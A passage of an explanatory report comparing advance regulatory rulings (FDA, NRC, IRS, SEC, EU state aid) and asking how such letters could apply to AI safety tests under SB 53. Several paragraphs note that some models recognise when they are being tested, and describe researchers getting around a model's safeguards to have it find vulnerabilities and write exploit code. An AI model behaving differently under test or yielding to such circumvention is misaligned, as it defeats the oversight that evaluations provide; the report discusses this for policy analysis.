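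When the FDA refused approval that month, it acknowledged that Amarin had run ANCHOR as agreed and met the trial's goals, but it wanted evidence that Vascepa reduced cardiovascular events. Ten days later, Amarin sued over what it could tell doctors about the unapproved use. The suit didn't contest the loss of the agreement. The court allowed Amarin to make truthful statements that didn't mislead, and the two sides settled in March 2016, according to WLF's *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. FDA* (2015).

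REDUCE-IT eventually provided the evidence, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Amarin's Vascepa Approved to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk* (2019). The FDA (2019) approved Vascepa as an additional treatment for adults with raised triglycerides who also had either cardiovascular disease or diabetes plus other risk factors. Even then, AJMC's *FDA Approves Vascepa as Add-on Therapy to Reduce CV Risk* noted, the agency said the way the drug reduced cardiovascular events was "not completely understood". The FDA may have been right not to trust the surrogate, even though the drug worked.

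The agreement gave Amarin limited protection. For more than four years, reviewers couldn't ask for a larger trial or a different endpoint just because they had come to prefer one. The protection ended once other people's research undermined the endpoint. Amarin was never promised approval. Engelmayer wrote that the FDA "must approve" a drug that meets the agreed benchmarks, but the agency's own account fits the statute better, since the statute covers only the trial's design and size.

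Rescissions are rare. The FDA reports that its main drug centre issued more than 1,000 agreements from 1997 through 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. Rosebraugh counted ten rescissions among about 1,000 agreements over seven years. The periods differ, but both rates are about 1% or lower. Companies still worry about rescissions. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty*, each one makes the procedure less valuable, particularly when the company has already finished the trial.

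### Nuclear methods and reactor designs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, can approve a technical method once and let many plants use it. A company submits the method in a topical report, which might describe a computer model, a component design or a way of testing equipment. The NRC's *General Information on Topical Reports* says the subject must need a safety evaluation, and staff must be able to evaluate it separately from any one licence application. The report should normally be useful to several plants or for several requests.

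The approved version of the report includes the staff's questions, the company's answers and the staff's safety evaluation. Later users can therefore see why the staff accepted the method and under what conditions, whereas readers of the SEC's DoubleZero letter could see only the company's arguments.

A plant operator that relies on the report must show that its use falls within those conditions, and NRC staff check this every time. For example, if the staff approved a computer model for temperatures up to 1,000 degrees, an operator couldn't rely on the approval at 1,200 degrees. The staff wouldn't have to review the whole model again for a plant that stayed within the limit. According to the NRC's *Topical Report Submittal Procedure*, nobody can cite a report in a new licence application once the NRC has marked it as withdrawn.

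The NRC can also certify a complete reactor design, which several plants may then use. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Finality of standard design certifications*, the Commission can't change or withdraw the certified information while the certification is in effect unless it finds, in a public rulemaking, that the change

1. brings the design or the plants into compliance with the rules in force when the NRC certified it
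2. is necessary for adequate protection of public health and safety or national security
3. reduces an unnecessary burden while maintaining protection
4. supplies design details that inspectors need to verify
5. corrects a material error
6. substantially improves safety, reliability or security at a justified cost
7. makes certified designs more standardised.

This list is longer than a reader might expect from the word "finality", and much of the protection comes from the procedure. The Commission must let the public comment on a change and consider whether its benefits justify its costs for plants that already have a licence or have applied for one. It can skip that comparison only when the change is necessary for adequate protection. A change applies to every plant that uses the design, except where it is technically irrelevant.

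The Commission has even less freedom to change the certified part of a design at just one plant. It must show special circumstances, and the change must be necessary for adequate protection or compliance with the original rules. In later licensing decisions, it generally does not reopen questions it settled during certification. An equivalent rule applies under Part 53, the NRC's newer licensing regulations, according to CustomsMobile's *Finality of standard design certifications*.

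The FDA can agree to a trial protocol, which is only a way of testing a drug, but the NRC can approve a reactor design itself. It can do this because it has already reviewed the engineering and the design stays the same. Inspections and tests must still confirm that the finished plant matches the design.

The NRC is now trying to reuse more of this earlier work, partly to meet licensing deadlines set by a 2025 executive order. An NRC rule from October 2026 lets applicants draw on safety authorisations that the Energy Department or the Department of War gave to demonstration reactors. In November the agency narrowed the role of its independent expert committee to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). These changes may save time on familiar designs,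 but an AI regulator would have few of those.

### Approving changes before they happen

Upstart gave up its second no-action letter because officials needed time to review the changes it wanted to make to its lending model. The FDA avoids much of this delay for medical devices by letting manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews together with the device.

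Section 515C of the same statute that governs drug trials lets a device manufacturer make changes without filing another application, if the changes are consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The FDA has noted that this applies to every type of device, though it has also issued guidance specifically on AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

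In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes and explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the software, and release the update. It also sets acceptance criteria, the results the new version must achieve. If a change isn't in the plan, or the new version can't meet the criteria, the manufacturer has to make a new submission (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The manufacturer of a program that looks for broken bones in X-rays might expect to retrain it for new scanners. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of images, with no more false alarms than before. A version that meets these requirements and the plan's other conditions can go to hospitals straight away. If the manufacturer wants the program to look for tumours as well, it must go back to the FDA, however well the new version performs.

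The FDA approves the test and the passing score before the updated software exists, and the manufacturer runs the test. An advance pricing agreement with the IRS works much the same way. The approach suits a fracture detector because the program has one job and experts can usually agree on the right answer. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, and further training may give it abilities nobody thought to cover in the plan.

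### How AI tests compare

These regulators can commit early because they and the companies agree on measurable criteria and on the conditions under which a result holds. The regulators also have staff who can judge the method, and they can reopen the question if safety requires it. At the end of 2026, tests of AI models only partly meet these requirements.

For dangerous capabilities, measurement is the easiest requirement to meet. Testers can report, for example, how many hacking tasks a model completes. But developers usually define their danger thresholds by what a model could do in the real world, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. A test score is therefore a surrogate, as triglycerides were in the ANCHOR trial, and researchers have far less evidence about how well it predicts harm than they had for triglycerides. OpenAI had the same problem with long-range autonomy, for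 which it had only proxy tests.

A regulator could still agree that a model scoring below a certain level on a named test doesn't reach a developer's "High" category. If researchers later found that models with low scores gave criminals substantial help, the regulator would have to withdraw the agreement, as the FDA did with Amarin's.

The conditions also matter because a model's score depends on the tools, instructions and computing time that testers give it. A developer could list these in its request, as a nuclear company states the limits of a method. But after release, customers may connect the model to other tools, and users may find better ways to instruct it. Unlike nuclear equipment, some recent models can also recognise that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour in ordinary use.

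Tests of safeguards are even less reliable. Testers try to get past a model's protections and count how often they succeed, but the result depends on their skill, time and access. Researchers have repeatedly broken protections that did well in earlier tests, so one group's failure to get through doesn't show that others will fail too.

A regulator could use the FDA's approach to partly settle whether a model's safeguards are "sufficient". It could agree with the developer beforehand on how many teams will attack the model, for how long, with what access, and what will count as a successful attack. The developer would then know what evidence the regulator would accept, which it doesn't know now, but it still wouldn't have a ruling that the safeguards are sufficient.

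Somebody in government would have to judge whether such a test was any good. The UK AI Security Institute and a few similar bodies employ people who can do this. But the field is only a few years old, and no AI regulator has experience comparable to the FDA's, which has made more than 1,000 trial agreements. The California attorney general's lawyers would probably need technical help to assess even one such test.

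A safety exception is easy to write, but it might apply much more often to AI models than it does to drugs. The three trials that led to the withdrawal of Amarin's agreement appeared over three years, whereas researchers can find a new way around an AI model's safeguards within weeks. Developers would get little certainty from an agreement if the regulator withdrew it each time this happened, but a regulator that kept the agreement in place would be relying on a test it knew was inadequate.

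Approving a test in advance is also less risky for the FDA because it makes another decision before the company can market the drug for the new use. When it lost confidence in triglycerides, it could still refuse Amarin's application. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. A California official who agreed to a safety test would have no later application to refuse, and might learn that the test was flawed only after the model was released.

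## Who can still act against a company that holds a favourable letter?

If the California attorney general approved a developer's safety test, the approval would restrain only the attorney general, who might later reconsider it. Federal departments, foreign governments, shareholders and customers could still act against the company.

### The issuer, after a change of view

A company whose regulator goes back on a letter will probably think first of estoppel, a rule that can hold someone to a statement that another person relied on. If a landlord tells a tenant that the rent isn't due until June, and the tenant spends the money on something else, a court may stop the landlord from evicting the tenant in May. The tenant must show that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused harm.

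Arguing that you relied on official advice rarely works against the US government, as Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder in San Diego, discovered. He had retired on a disability annuity because of poor eyesight, and would lose it if he earned 80% or more of his old job's pay. In 1986 he had a chance to work overtime as a school-bus driver, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him he would lose the annuity only if he reached the limit two years in a row, and gave him an official form that said the same. But Congress had shortened the period to one year in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986 and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993.

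In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled against a man who had relied on an official's mistaken advice. The Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only where Congress has authorised them, and the Court held that an official's mistake can't supply that authority. The justices worried that the government would give the public less free advice if it had to pay for every error. They also noted that the Court had "reversed every finding of estoppel that we have reviewed".

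The US Supreme Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government. The constitutional ground wouldn't apply to a company resisting a penalty, because the company isn't asking for money from the Treasury. But the company would still face the general rule. *209. Estoppel*, an archived US Department of Justice manual page for government lawyers, summarises the rule as saying that nobody can estop the federal government from enforcing public laws, even if the result is hard on a particular person.

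SB 53 is a state law, and California's courts are more willing than federal courts to hold the government to its assurances. In *City of Long Beach v. Mansell* (1970), the state's supreme court allowed estoppel against public bodies where the injustice of refusing it is serious enough to justify the effect on public policy. A developer that released a model in reliance on the attorney general's written assurance could try this argument, but a judge would weigh the developer's losses against the public's interest in a safety law, and the argument would be hard to win after an accident.

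### Fair notice and the PHH case

A company has a better chance if it argues that it had no fair notice. The constitutional guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing people for conduct they had no reasonable way of knowing was illegal. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1973, when it held that a company accused of discharging industrial waste into a river without a permit could defend itself by showing that the Army Corps of Engineers' regulations had misled it into thinking it didn't need one.

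*PHH v. CFPB* extended this protection to a case where a new agency had taken over enforcement from an old one. PHH, a mortgage lender, referred borrowers to mortgage insurers, which then bought reinsurance (insurance for insurers) from a PHH subsidiary. A 1974 statute bans kickbacks for such referrals but allows payments for services actually provided. In 1997 the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which then enforced the statute, told another lender, Countrywide, in a letter that this kind of arrangement was lawful if the insurers received real reinsurance and paid no more than it was worth.

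The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over enforcement in 2011 and brought a case against PHH. An administrative judge recommended that the company give up $6.4 million. In 2015 the bureau's director, Richard Cordray, rejected the housing department's reading of the statute and raised the amount to $109 million, for payments going back to 2008.

A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington threw out his order in October 2016, holding that the housing department had read the statute correctly. The panel added that even if the bureau's reading had been permissible, due process barred the bureau from applying it to what PHH did while the earlier reading was in effect. It compared the bureau to a police officer who tells a pedestrian where to cross and then writes a ticket for jaywalking.

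The full court reheard the case, mainly to decide whether the bureau's structure was constitutional. In January 2018 it upheld the structure but reinstated the panel's rulings on the mortgage statute and on PHH's past conduct. The bureau dropped the case in June 2018. The Supreme Court struck down part of the bureau's structure in another case in 2020, but that didn't affect PHH's victory on the other points.

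Estoppel would bind the government to its earlier statement even where that statement was contrary to law. Fair notice only prevents the government from penalising what the company has already done, so the bureau could have announced a stricter reading for the future if the statute allowed one. Fair notice works much like the IRS's practice of revoking rulings only prospectively, except that a court can enforce fair notice.

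PHH also won without a letter of its own. It relied on a department's stated view of what the law meant. A company with only a no-action letter will find it harder to argue that a later case took it by surprise.

### Another government, applying other law

In 1991 and 2007 Ireland's tax authority gave two Apple subsidiaries rulings on how to work out their taxable profits. Both were incorporated in Ireland but, under the rules of the time, were not tax residents there, so Ireland taxed only what their Irish branches earned. The rulings let them attribute most of their income to "head offices" that had no employees or premises. According to the European Commission, one of the subsidiaries made about €16 billion in profit in 2011, and Ireland taxed about €50 million of it.

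Ireland stood by its rulings, but the European Commission challenged them. The Commission enforces the EU's state aid rules, which prohibit governments from distorting competition by giving selected companies an advantage. In August 2016 it decided that the rulings had given Apple such an advantage, and ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest from the company for 2003 to 2014. A lower EU court annulled the decision in 2020, but on 10 September 2024 the EU Court of Justice overturned that judgment and upheld the Commission's order.

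Irish officials could decide what Apple owed under Irish tax law, but only the Commission can approve state aid, and nobody had asked it to. The rulings did not protect Apple because the Commission objected to Ireland issuing them. EU courts also don't normally let a company rely on its government's assurance if the government never notified the Commission of the aid. Arguing that it lacked fair notice was little help to Apple, since EU law treats recovery as restoring the earlier position rather than as a punishment. Ireland had to collect the money even though it had fought the case on Apple's side.

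Such challenges often fail. The Commission lost similar cases over tax rulings for Starbucks, Fiat and Amazon, so a European tax ruling is usually safer than Apple's experience suggests. But a company can't rely on its home regulator to predict how another authority will judge the same facts. A Californian ruling that paid early access isn't "deployment" wouldn't settle whether the developer had placed its model on the European market under the EU's AI Act.

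### Shareholders, customers and the courts

Staff letters don't bind courts, so a private plaintiff can ask a judge to reach a different conclusion. Shareholders have done this with the SEC letters that used to let companies leave proposals off the ballot.

In the early 1990s a clothing workers' union and several religious groups that held Wal-Mart shares proposed a shareholder vote on whether the company should report on its equal-employment policies. SEC staff wrote that they wouldn't recommend enforcement if Wal-Mart omitted the proposal. The groups sued, and in 1993 a federal judge in New York ordered the company to include it.

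Wal-Mart eventually won the second time. In 2014 staff let it omit a proposal from Trinity Church in New York about the sale of dangerous products, such as guns with high-capacity magazines. A Delaware judge ordered the company to include the proposal, but in 2015 an appeals court interpreted the rule for itself and reached the same result as the staff.

For an AI developer, the larger risk is a claim for damages. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, but somebody harmed by a model can sue for negligence, and investors can sue if the company misled them about its safety work. A business review letter would not have prevented subscribers from suing four AI companies in September over an alleged agreement to slow down, because private antitrust plaintiffs don't need the Justice Department's consent. They can also claim triple damages.

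A letter may still help the company in these cases as evidence of good faith. To win a securities fraud claim, investors must generally prove that the company intended to mislead them or was reckless, and an official's agreement with the company's reading of a safety commitment would make that harder to prove. In a negligence case, the letter would be some evidence that the developer took reasonable care. The letter would hardly matter where the law imposes liability regardless of fault.

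If the developer used the letter this way, the plaintiffs' lawyers would want to compare the original request with the company's internal test results. An omission that the regulator never noticed might then become the best evidence against the company.

Congress has sometimes made good-faith reliance on an official's ruling a complete defence. Under the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, an employer that relied in good faith on a written ruling from the head of the Labor Department's wage division isn't liable to its workers for unpaid minimum wages or overtime. The defence holds even if the official later withdraws the ruling or a court finds it wrong. Workers then lose their back pay because of the official's mistake, which may be why such provisions are uncommon.

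### A federal department with a different power

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models three days after the company released them. Anthropic had no favourable letter, as far as is known, but it had worked with the government on testing before the launch.

Much of that contact was routine. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that developers volunteer. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that every major American developer, including Anthropic, had an agreement with CAISI, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

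On 2 June the president signed an executive order setting up a wider voluntary scheme, in which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing or pre-clearance requirement. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials told Anthropic that its next release would be the scheme's first test case.

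Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the release. One unnamed person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but nobody has published such an approval.

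Researchers at Amazon then got around the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

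The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends these to companies that export chip technology to China, usually about particular customers, and that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Lutnick relied on

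- a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Companies had reason to think that this kind of access wasn't an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, by the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security. Until then, the bureau had consistently held that a company wasn't exporting cloud software if it let foreigners use it remotely without transferring the technology or source code. Businesses across the industry had relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter. Congress was also considering a bill to give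 the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought the bureau lacked it.

The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness" and hadn't taken the government's concerns seriously. A source close to the company said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter, according to iTnews.

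In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the legal basis. They asked whether Lutnick had followed the statute's procedure for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that this kind of letter didn't require one. S&P Global (2026) reported that when Kessler was asked whether his bureau had analysed the models itself, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. CAISI and the bureau, which restricts the models' export, are both part of the Commerce Department, which Lutnick heads.

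Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress". The government removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

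Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. It said CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". It also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and computing power to test them.

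The legal argument was still unsettled when the controls ended. One customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued because the order cut off its employees in Canada. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. This threat gives companies a strong reason to take part but no assurance that doing so will protect them.

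The Anthropic episode shows that extensive contact with one office may not restrain another, even in the same department. It doesn't show how the government treats a company that holds a letter, because the Commerce Department didn't break a written promise to Anthropic. An official reading of SB 53 would have made no difference, because Lutnick used a federal power that doesn't depend on whether a developer follows its own framework. A letter from the export bureau might have helped more, although what happened to the bureau's three advisory opinions gives reason for doubt.

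### Valuing a letter

As a rule of thumb, a letter protects a company more when its issuer controls more of the enforcement power. An IRS ruling gives strong protection because the IRS is the main body that can challenge a company's federal income tax return. The health inspector general's opinions give less. Congress made them binding on the health department, but they don't bind the Justice Department, which prosecutes the crime of paying kickbacks.

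A letter from California's attorney general would cover all of SB 53's civil penalties but none of the other claims a developer might face after a bad launch. In New York, where one office will oversee developers and the attorney general will sue them, a letter from the oversight office alone would cover less. In both states this coverage is a maximum, and a developer should expect less protection if the issuer remains free to change its mind.

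## Are the letters published, and what do they do for competitors and the public?

A ruling can affect people who didn't request it. A competitor may want the same treatment, and a customer or shareholder may object to it, but they can act only if they know the ruling exists. The SEC and the IRS both publish their answers, in different ways.

The SEC releases no-action letters with the names left in. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*, anyone may read and copy both the request and the staff's reply as soon as practicable after the staff respond. A requester can ask for a delay of up to 120 days but must explain why. Its letter must also list every section and rule involved at the top, which helps other lawyers find it later.

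Section 6110 of the *Internal Revenue Code* requires the IRS to delete the taxpayer's name, address and other identifying details from a ruling, along with trade secrets and confidential business information. The public can read the rest 75 to 90 days after the IRS notifies the taxpayer. If the transaction isn't finished by then, the taxpayer can ask for extensions that may keep the ruling private for almost a year.

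A taxpayer that wants more deleted can sue in the Tax Court, anonymously if appropriate. Other people can sue to have more disclosed, and whoever opposes that must justify the secrecy. Anyone can also ask for the background file, which has the same kinds of deletions. It includes the taxpayer's request and its correspondence with the IRS.

Under section 6110, a ruling "may not be used or cited as precedent" unless IRS regulations provide otherwise. Congress exempted excise tax rulings, which keep whatever precedential force they had before. The SEC's publication rule contains no such ban.

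### How the SEC came to publish

Before the SEC began publishing its no-action letters, only the lawyer who had requested one knew what the staff thought. In *The Freedom of Information Act and the Agencies*, Smith (1970), then an SEC commissioner, called this the main administrative defect of the process.

The staff knew their own past decisions. Lockhart found that they kept a card index of important letters and an internal treatise they called "The Bible". Staff memos on 45 requests that went to the Commission over one year cited earlier Commission-approved decisions at least 14 times. Lockhart called the letters "nonpublic public law" because the staff applied these precedents to people who could not look them up.

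Publication raised a privacy problem. People who wanted to resell shares wrote to the staff about divorces, lost jobs and children in hospital. Smith thought it unfair to make them choose between publishing such details and going without advice. He wanted the SEC to adopt, at the same time, objective conditions for resales, which later became Rule 144.

In June 1970 ACUS recommended that the SEC publish the letters and protect confidential information by deleting details, preparing a separate public version or waiting a reasonable time before release. The SEC chose a waiting period, and in July it proposed a rule that would have released letters after ten days, or up to 60 days with good reason.

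Malcolm Mason, who wrote a separate statement on the ACUS recommendation, predicted that publication would ruin the service. He argued that if staff had to state facts and reasons in a letter that others would use as precedent, they would "no longer dare" to give quick, informal advice. The SEC published the letters, but its staff kept giving few reasons, as in the DoubleZero letter. This spared staff much of the burden that worried Mason, but it gave readers less than ACUS had wanted.

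### How the IRS was made to publish

The IRS had long published some of its positions as revenue rulings, which apply to everyone, but these were a small part of its output. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Reform Act of 1976* (1976), the agency issued about 2,000 private rulings on corporate reorganisations in 1974 and published 25 revenue rulings on the subject. A large law or accounting firm in Washington could keep a library of the private rulings its own clients had received and use it to advise other clients, but smaller firms had nothing comparable. The secrecy also led people to suspect that the IRS wasn't treating taxpayers equally.

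In February 1972 Tax Analysts and Advocates, a non-profit group, asked the IRS for rulings and related papers on mineral companies (Tax Notes, *Tax Analysts And Advocates v. IRS*, 2000). The rulings concerned which processes counted as "mining", which affected the size of a tax deduction. The IRS refused, arguing that letter rulings were part of confidential tax returns.

In 1974, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, required the IRS to release its letter rulings. In its opinion, reprinted in Tax Notes' *FOIA Requires Disclosure of Letter Rulings*, the court reasoned that a taxpayer is legally required to file a return but asks for a ruling voluntarily. Quoting an earlier decision, the judges wrote that the Act condemns "secret law". They let the IRS withhold memos that its head office had written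 about particular returns, because they were part of working out what a taxpayer owed.

That case concerned only two letter rulings, but the trailer maker Fruehauf sought every excise-tax ruling that the IRS had given to makers of trucks and trailers since 1947. In the Sixth Circuit's *Freuhauf Corporation et al. v. Internal Revenue Service* (1975), the IRS warned that disclosure would destroy its ruling programme. The judges found no proof of this in the record and said the agency should take the argument to Congress.

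The House wanted to publish tax rulings with the taxpayer's name, as the IRS had proposed in 1974. The Senate Finance Committee feared that companies would stop asking for rulings if their rivals could read about their finances, so its version left out the names. Congress enacted that version in 1976 as section 6110 of the tax code.

The committee said the IRS should delete anything that would let a reasonable person who knows the "appropriate community" identify the taxpayer. For a steel company, that community might be all steel producers. The IRS should also consider information that other sources were likely to reveal soon. To hide amounts, it could replace $400 and $450 with $8X and $9X, so that a reader could still follow the calculation.

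The ban on precedent was meant to keep rulings quick. The committee reasoned that if every published ruling could decide other people's cases, the IRS would have to review each one much more carefully, and taxpayers would wait longer for answers.

To discourage favouritism, Congress also requires the published copy to disclose when someone other than the taxpayer or its representative contacted the IRS about a pending ruling. The copy must show the date of the contact and the kind of person who made it, such as a member of Congress or a trade association. A court can order the IRS to name the taxpayer if there is evidence of undue influence.

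The programme survived, and the IRS still releases documents every Friday. The IRS's *Written Determinations* now lists 78,635 of them. But Congress exempted closing agreements and, in 1999, advance pricing agreements from publication, so the public can't read the contracts that give a company the most certainty.

### What secret rulings permitted in Luxembourg

Luxembourg gave companies advance tax rulings for years without publishing them. In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists released hundreds of these rulings, an event known as LuxLeaks. The accounting firm PwC had obtained them for more than 340 companies, including Pepsi, IKEA and FedEx.

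Many rulings approved arrangements that moved profits through Luxembourg. A subsidiary in a high-tax country might pay interest to a sister company in Luxembourg and deduct it from its taxable profit, and Luxembourg would agree to tax very little of that interest. For FedEx, Luxembourg agreed to tax only 0.25% of certain income passing through the arrangement.

Luxembourg's officials had approved these arrangements under their own law, and most of the lost revenue would have gone to other countries. Those countries' tax offices could see the deduction but usually not the ruling that explained it. Luxembourg prosecuted two former PwC employees, Antoine Deltour and Raphaël Halet, over the leak. Its highest court overturned Deltour's conviction in 2018. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Halet's conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

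The EU responded with a directive in December 2015. Since 2017, each member state's tax authority has had to send the others a summary of its cross-border rulings and advance pricing agreements through a central directory. A French tax inspector can now find out about a Luxembourg ruling that reduces French revenue. The public, including competitors of the companies that obtained the rulings, has no access to the directory, and the European Commission receives only limited information, without the companies' names.

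### Letters as working law

Once a letter is published, other lawyers use it, whatever its legal status. In 1988 SEC staff wrote a no-action letter to Exxon Capital, a financing company that planned to sell securities privately and then exchange them for registered ones that investors could freely resell. Other companies copied the method, and lawyers still call such a deal an "Exxon Capital exchange offer". In 1998 the SEC proposed ending the practice but never did.

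Tax lawyers do much the same with private letter rulings, despite the ban on citing them as precedent. The Supreme Court said in 1962 that unpublished rulings can show how the IRS interprets a statute, even though other taxpayers can't rely on them. Treasury regulations also count a private ruling as one of the authorities that can protect a taxpayer from a penalty for understating its tax, though the taxpayer may still owe the tax itself.

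A published letter has some value to a competitor, which learns what officials accepted once and can design its own plan to match. But the competitor doesn't get the requester's protection, and officials may refuse to issue a similar letter if they later decide the first was a mistake.

### When a rival has the ruling and you don't

*International Business Machines Corporation v. the United States* (1965), a U.S. Court of Claims case, concerned a tax ruling given to Remington Rand, IBM's only competitor in large electronic computers. Both companies paid a 10% excise tax on business machines. On 13 April 1955 Remington Rand asked the IRS to rule that certain of its computers weren't taxable, and the IRS agreed by telegram two days later.

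IBM heard about the telegram from its customers. In July it requested the same ruling for a machine that was identical in all significant respects, in a letter headed "Urgent! Please Expedite". The IRS refused more than two years later. It also revoked Remington Rand's ruling, but only from February 1958. Remington Rand had received a refund for the period before the telegram, so its machines were free of tax for six years. IBM, which had paid the tax throughout, sued for $13.3 million.

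IBM didn't deny that the law taxed its machines, but the U.S. Court of Claims ruled in its favour under section 7805(b), which lets the IRS decide whether a ruling applies to the past. The court held that the IRS had to use this power fairly, and that it abused its discretion by applying IBM's unfavourable ruling to the same years for which it had spared Remington Rand.

The court said IBM had no right to rely on Remington Rand's telegram. IBM won because it had promptly asked for its own ruling and was entitled to fair treatment when the answer came. It didn't have to prove that it had lost sales.

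Chief Judge Cowen dissented. He agreed that the IRS had treated IBM unfairly, but thought Congress had given the IRS this power to protect people who had relied on an earlier position, and IBM hadn't shown that it had relied on one. He also pointed out that in 1956 the Senate had passed an amendment that would have let taxpayers rely on other people's unpublished rulings, but the House had never acted on it.

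Within months, the Court of Claims declined to extend the decision to taxpayers who had never requested a ruling. Later courts have mostly confined it to close competitors that applied for the same treatment, and the Tax Court generally considers the IRS's treatment of other taxpayers irrelevant. Few companies can match IBM's facts. It had a single rival, their products were identical, and it applied for a ruling within three months of the rival's.

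A company that learns of a competitor's favourable ruling should therefore ask for its own at once. If it waits to see whether the agency objects, it probably won't be able to rely on the argument that succeeded for IBM.

### When staff withdraw a letter that an industry relied on

In 2009, FTC staff wrote to a single telemarketing company that the agency's restriction on prerecorded sales calls didn't cover "soundboard" software, which let the company's agents play recorded phrases to the person on the line instead of speaking. Other firms built businesses on the same interpretation.

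In November 2016 the staff changed their minds after complaints that agents were handling several calls at once and not responding properly to people's questions. The staff gave the industry six months to comply. A trade group, the Soundboard Association, sued, arguing that the FTC couldn't make the change without consulting the public and that the restriction violated free speech.

The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, in April 2018 by two votes to one. Courts can generally review an agency's decision only when it is final, meaning that it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The majority held that the 2016 letter failed the first requirement because it contained only the staff's opinion and the commissioners had not decided anything. The industry could have asked the commissioners for their own opinion.

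Judge Patricia Millett dissented. She thought a letter that told companies to change their business by a fixed date or risk enforcement was not tentative. The majority's rule is consistent, since staff advice can't bind the Commission whether it is favourable or unfavourable. But it leaves companies in a bad position, because they must either close a product line over an opinion that no court will review or keep it going and defend themselves if the Commission sues.

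### Can an outsider challenge somebody else's letter?

Outsiders face the same problem of finality, and two others. The first is standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that the challenged decision caused and that a court could repair. In 1976 the Supreme Court dismissed poor patients' challenge to an IRS ruling that let hospitals keep their charitable status while offering less free care. The justices thought it speculative whether the hospitals would have treated these patients without the ruling. Competitors can usually show an injury more easily because they can point to lost business.

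The other obstacle is the government's discretion over enforcement. An agency can't pursue every violation, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) federal courts have presumed that they can't review a decision not to pursue one. A no-action letter is close to a written form of that decision.

In *Board of Trade v. SEC* (1989), Chicago's two main futures exchanges asked a federal appeals court to overturn a no-action letter. A group of firms had set up a system for trading options on government bonds, and SEC staff wrote that they wouldn't recommend enforcement if the firms ran it without registering as an exchange. The system would compete with the Chicago exchanges, which had to comply with expensive regulation themselves.

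The court refused to review the letter, but the exchanges had also challenged a formal SEC order registering the company that would settle the system's trades. The court could review that order, and sent the matter back because the Commission had never decided whether the system was an exchange. The Commission then decided it wasn't, and the same court upheld that decision in 1991. The exchanges lost, but they forced the Commission to give a reasoned answer, which they could do only because the firms had needed a formal order as well as a staff letter.

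### What publication would mean for AI

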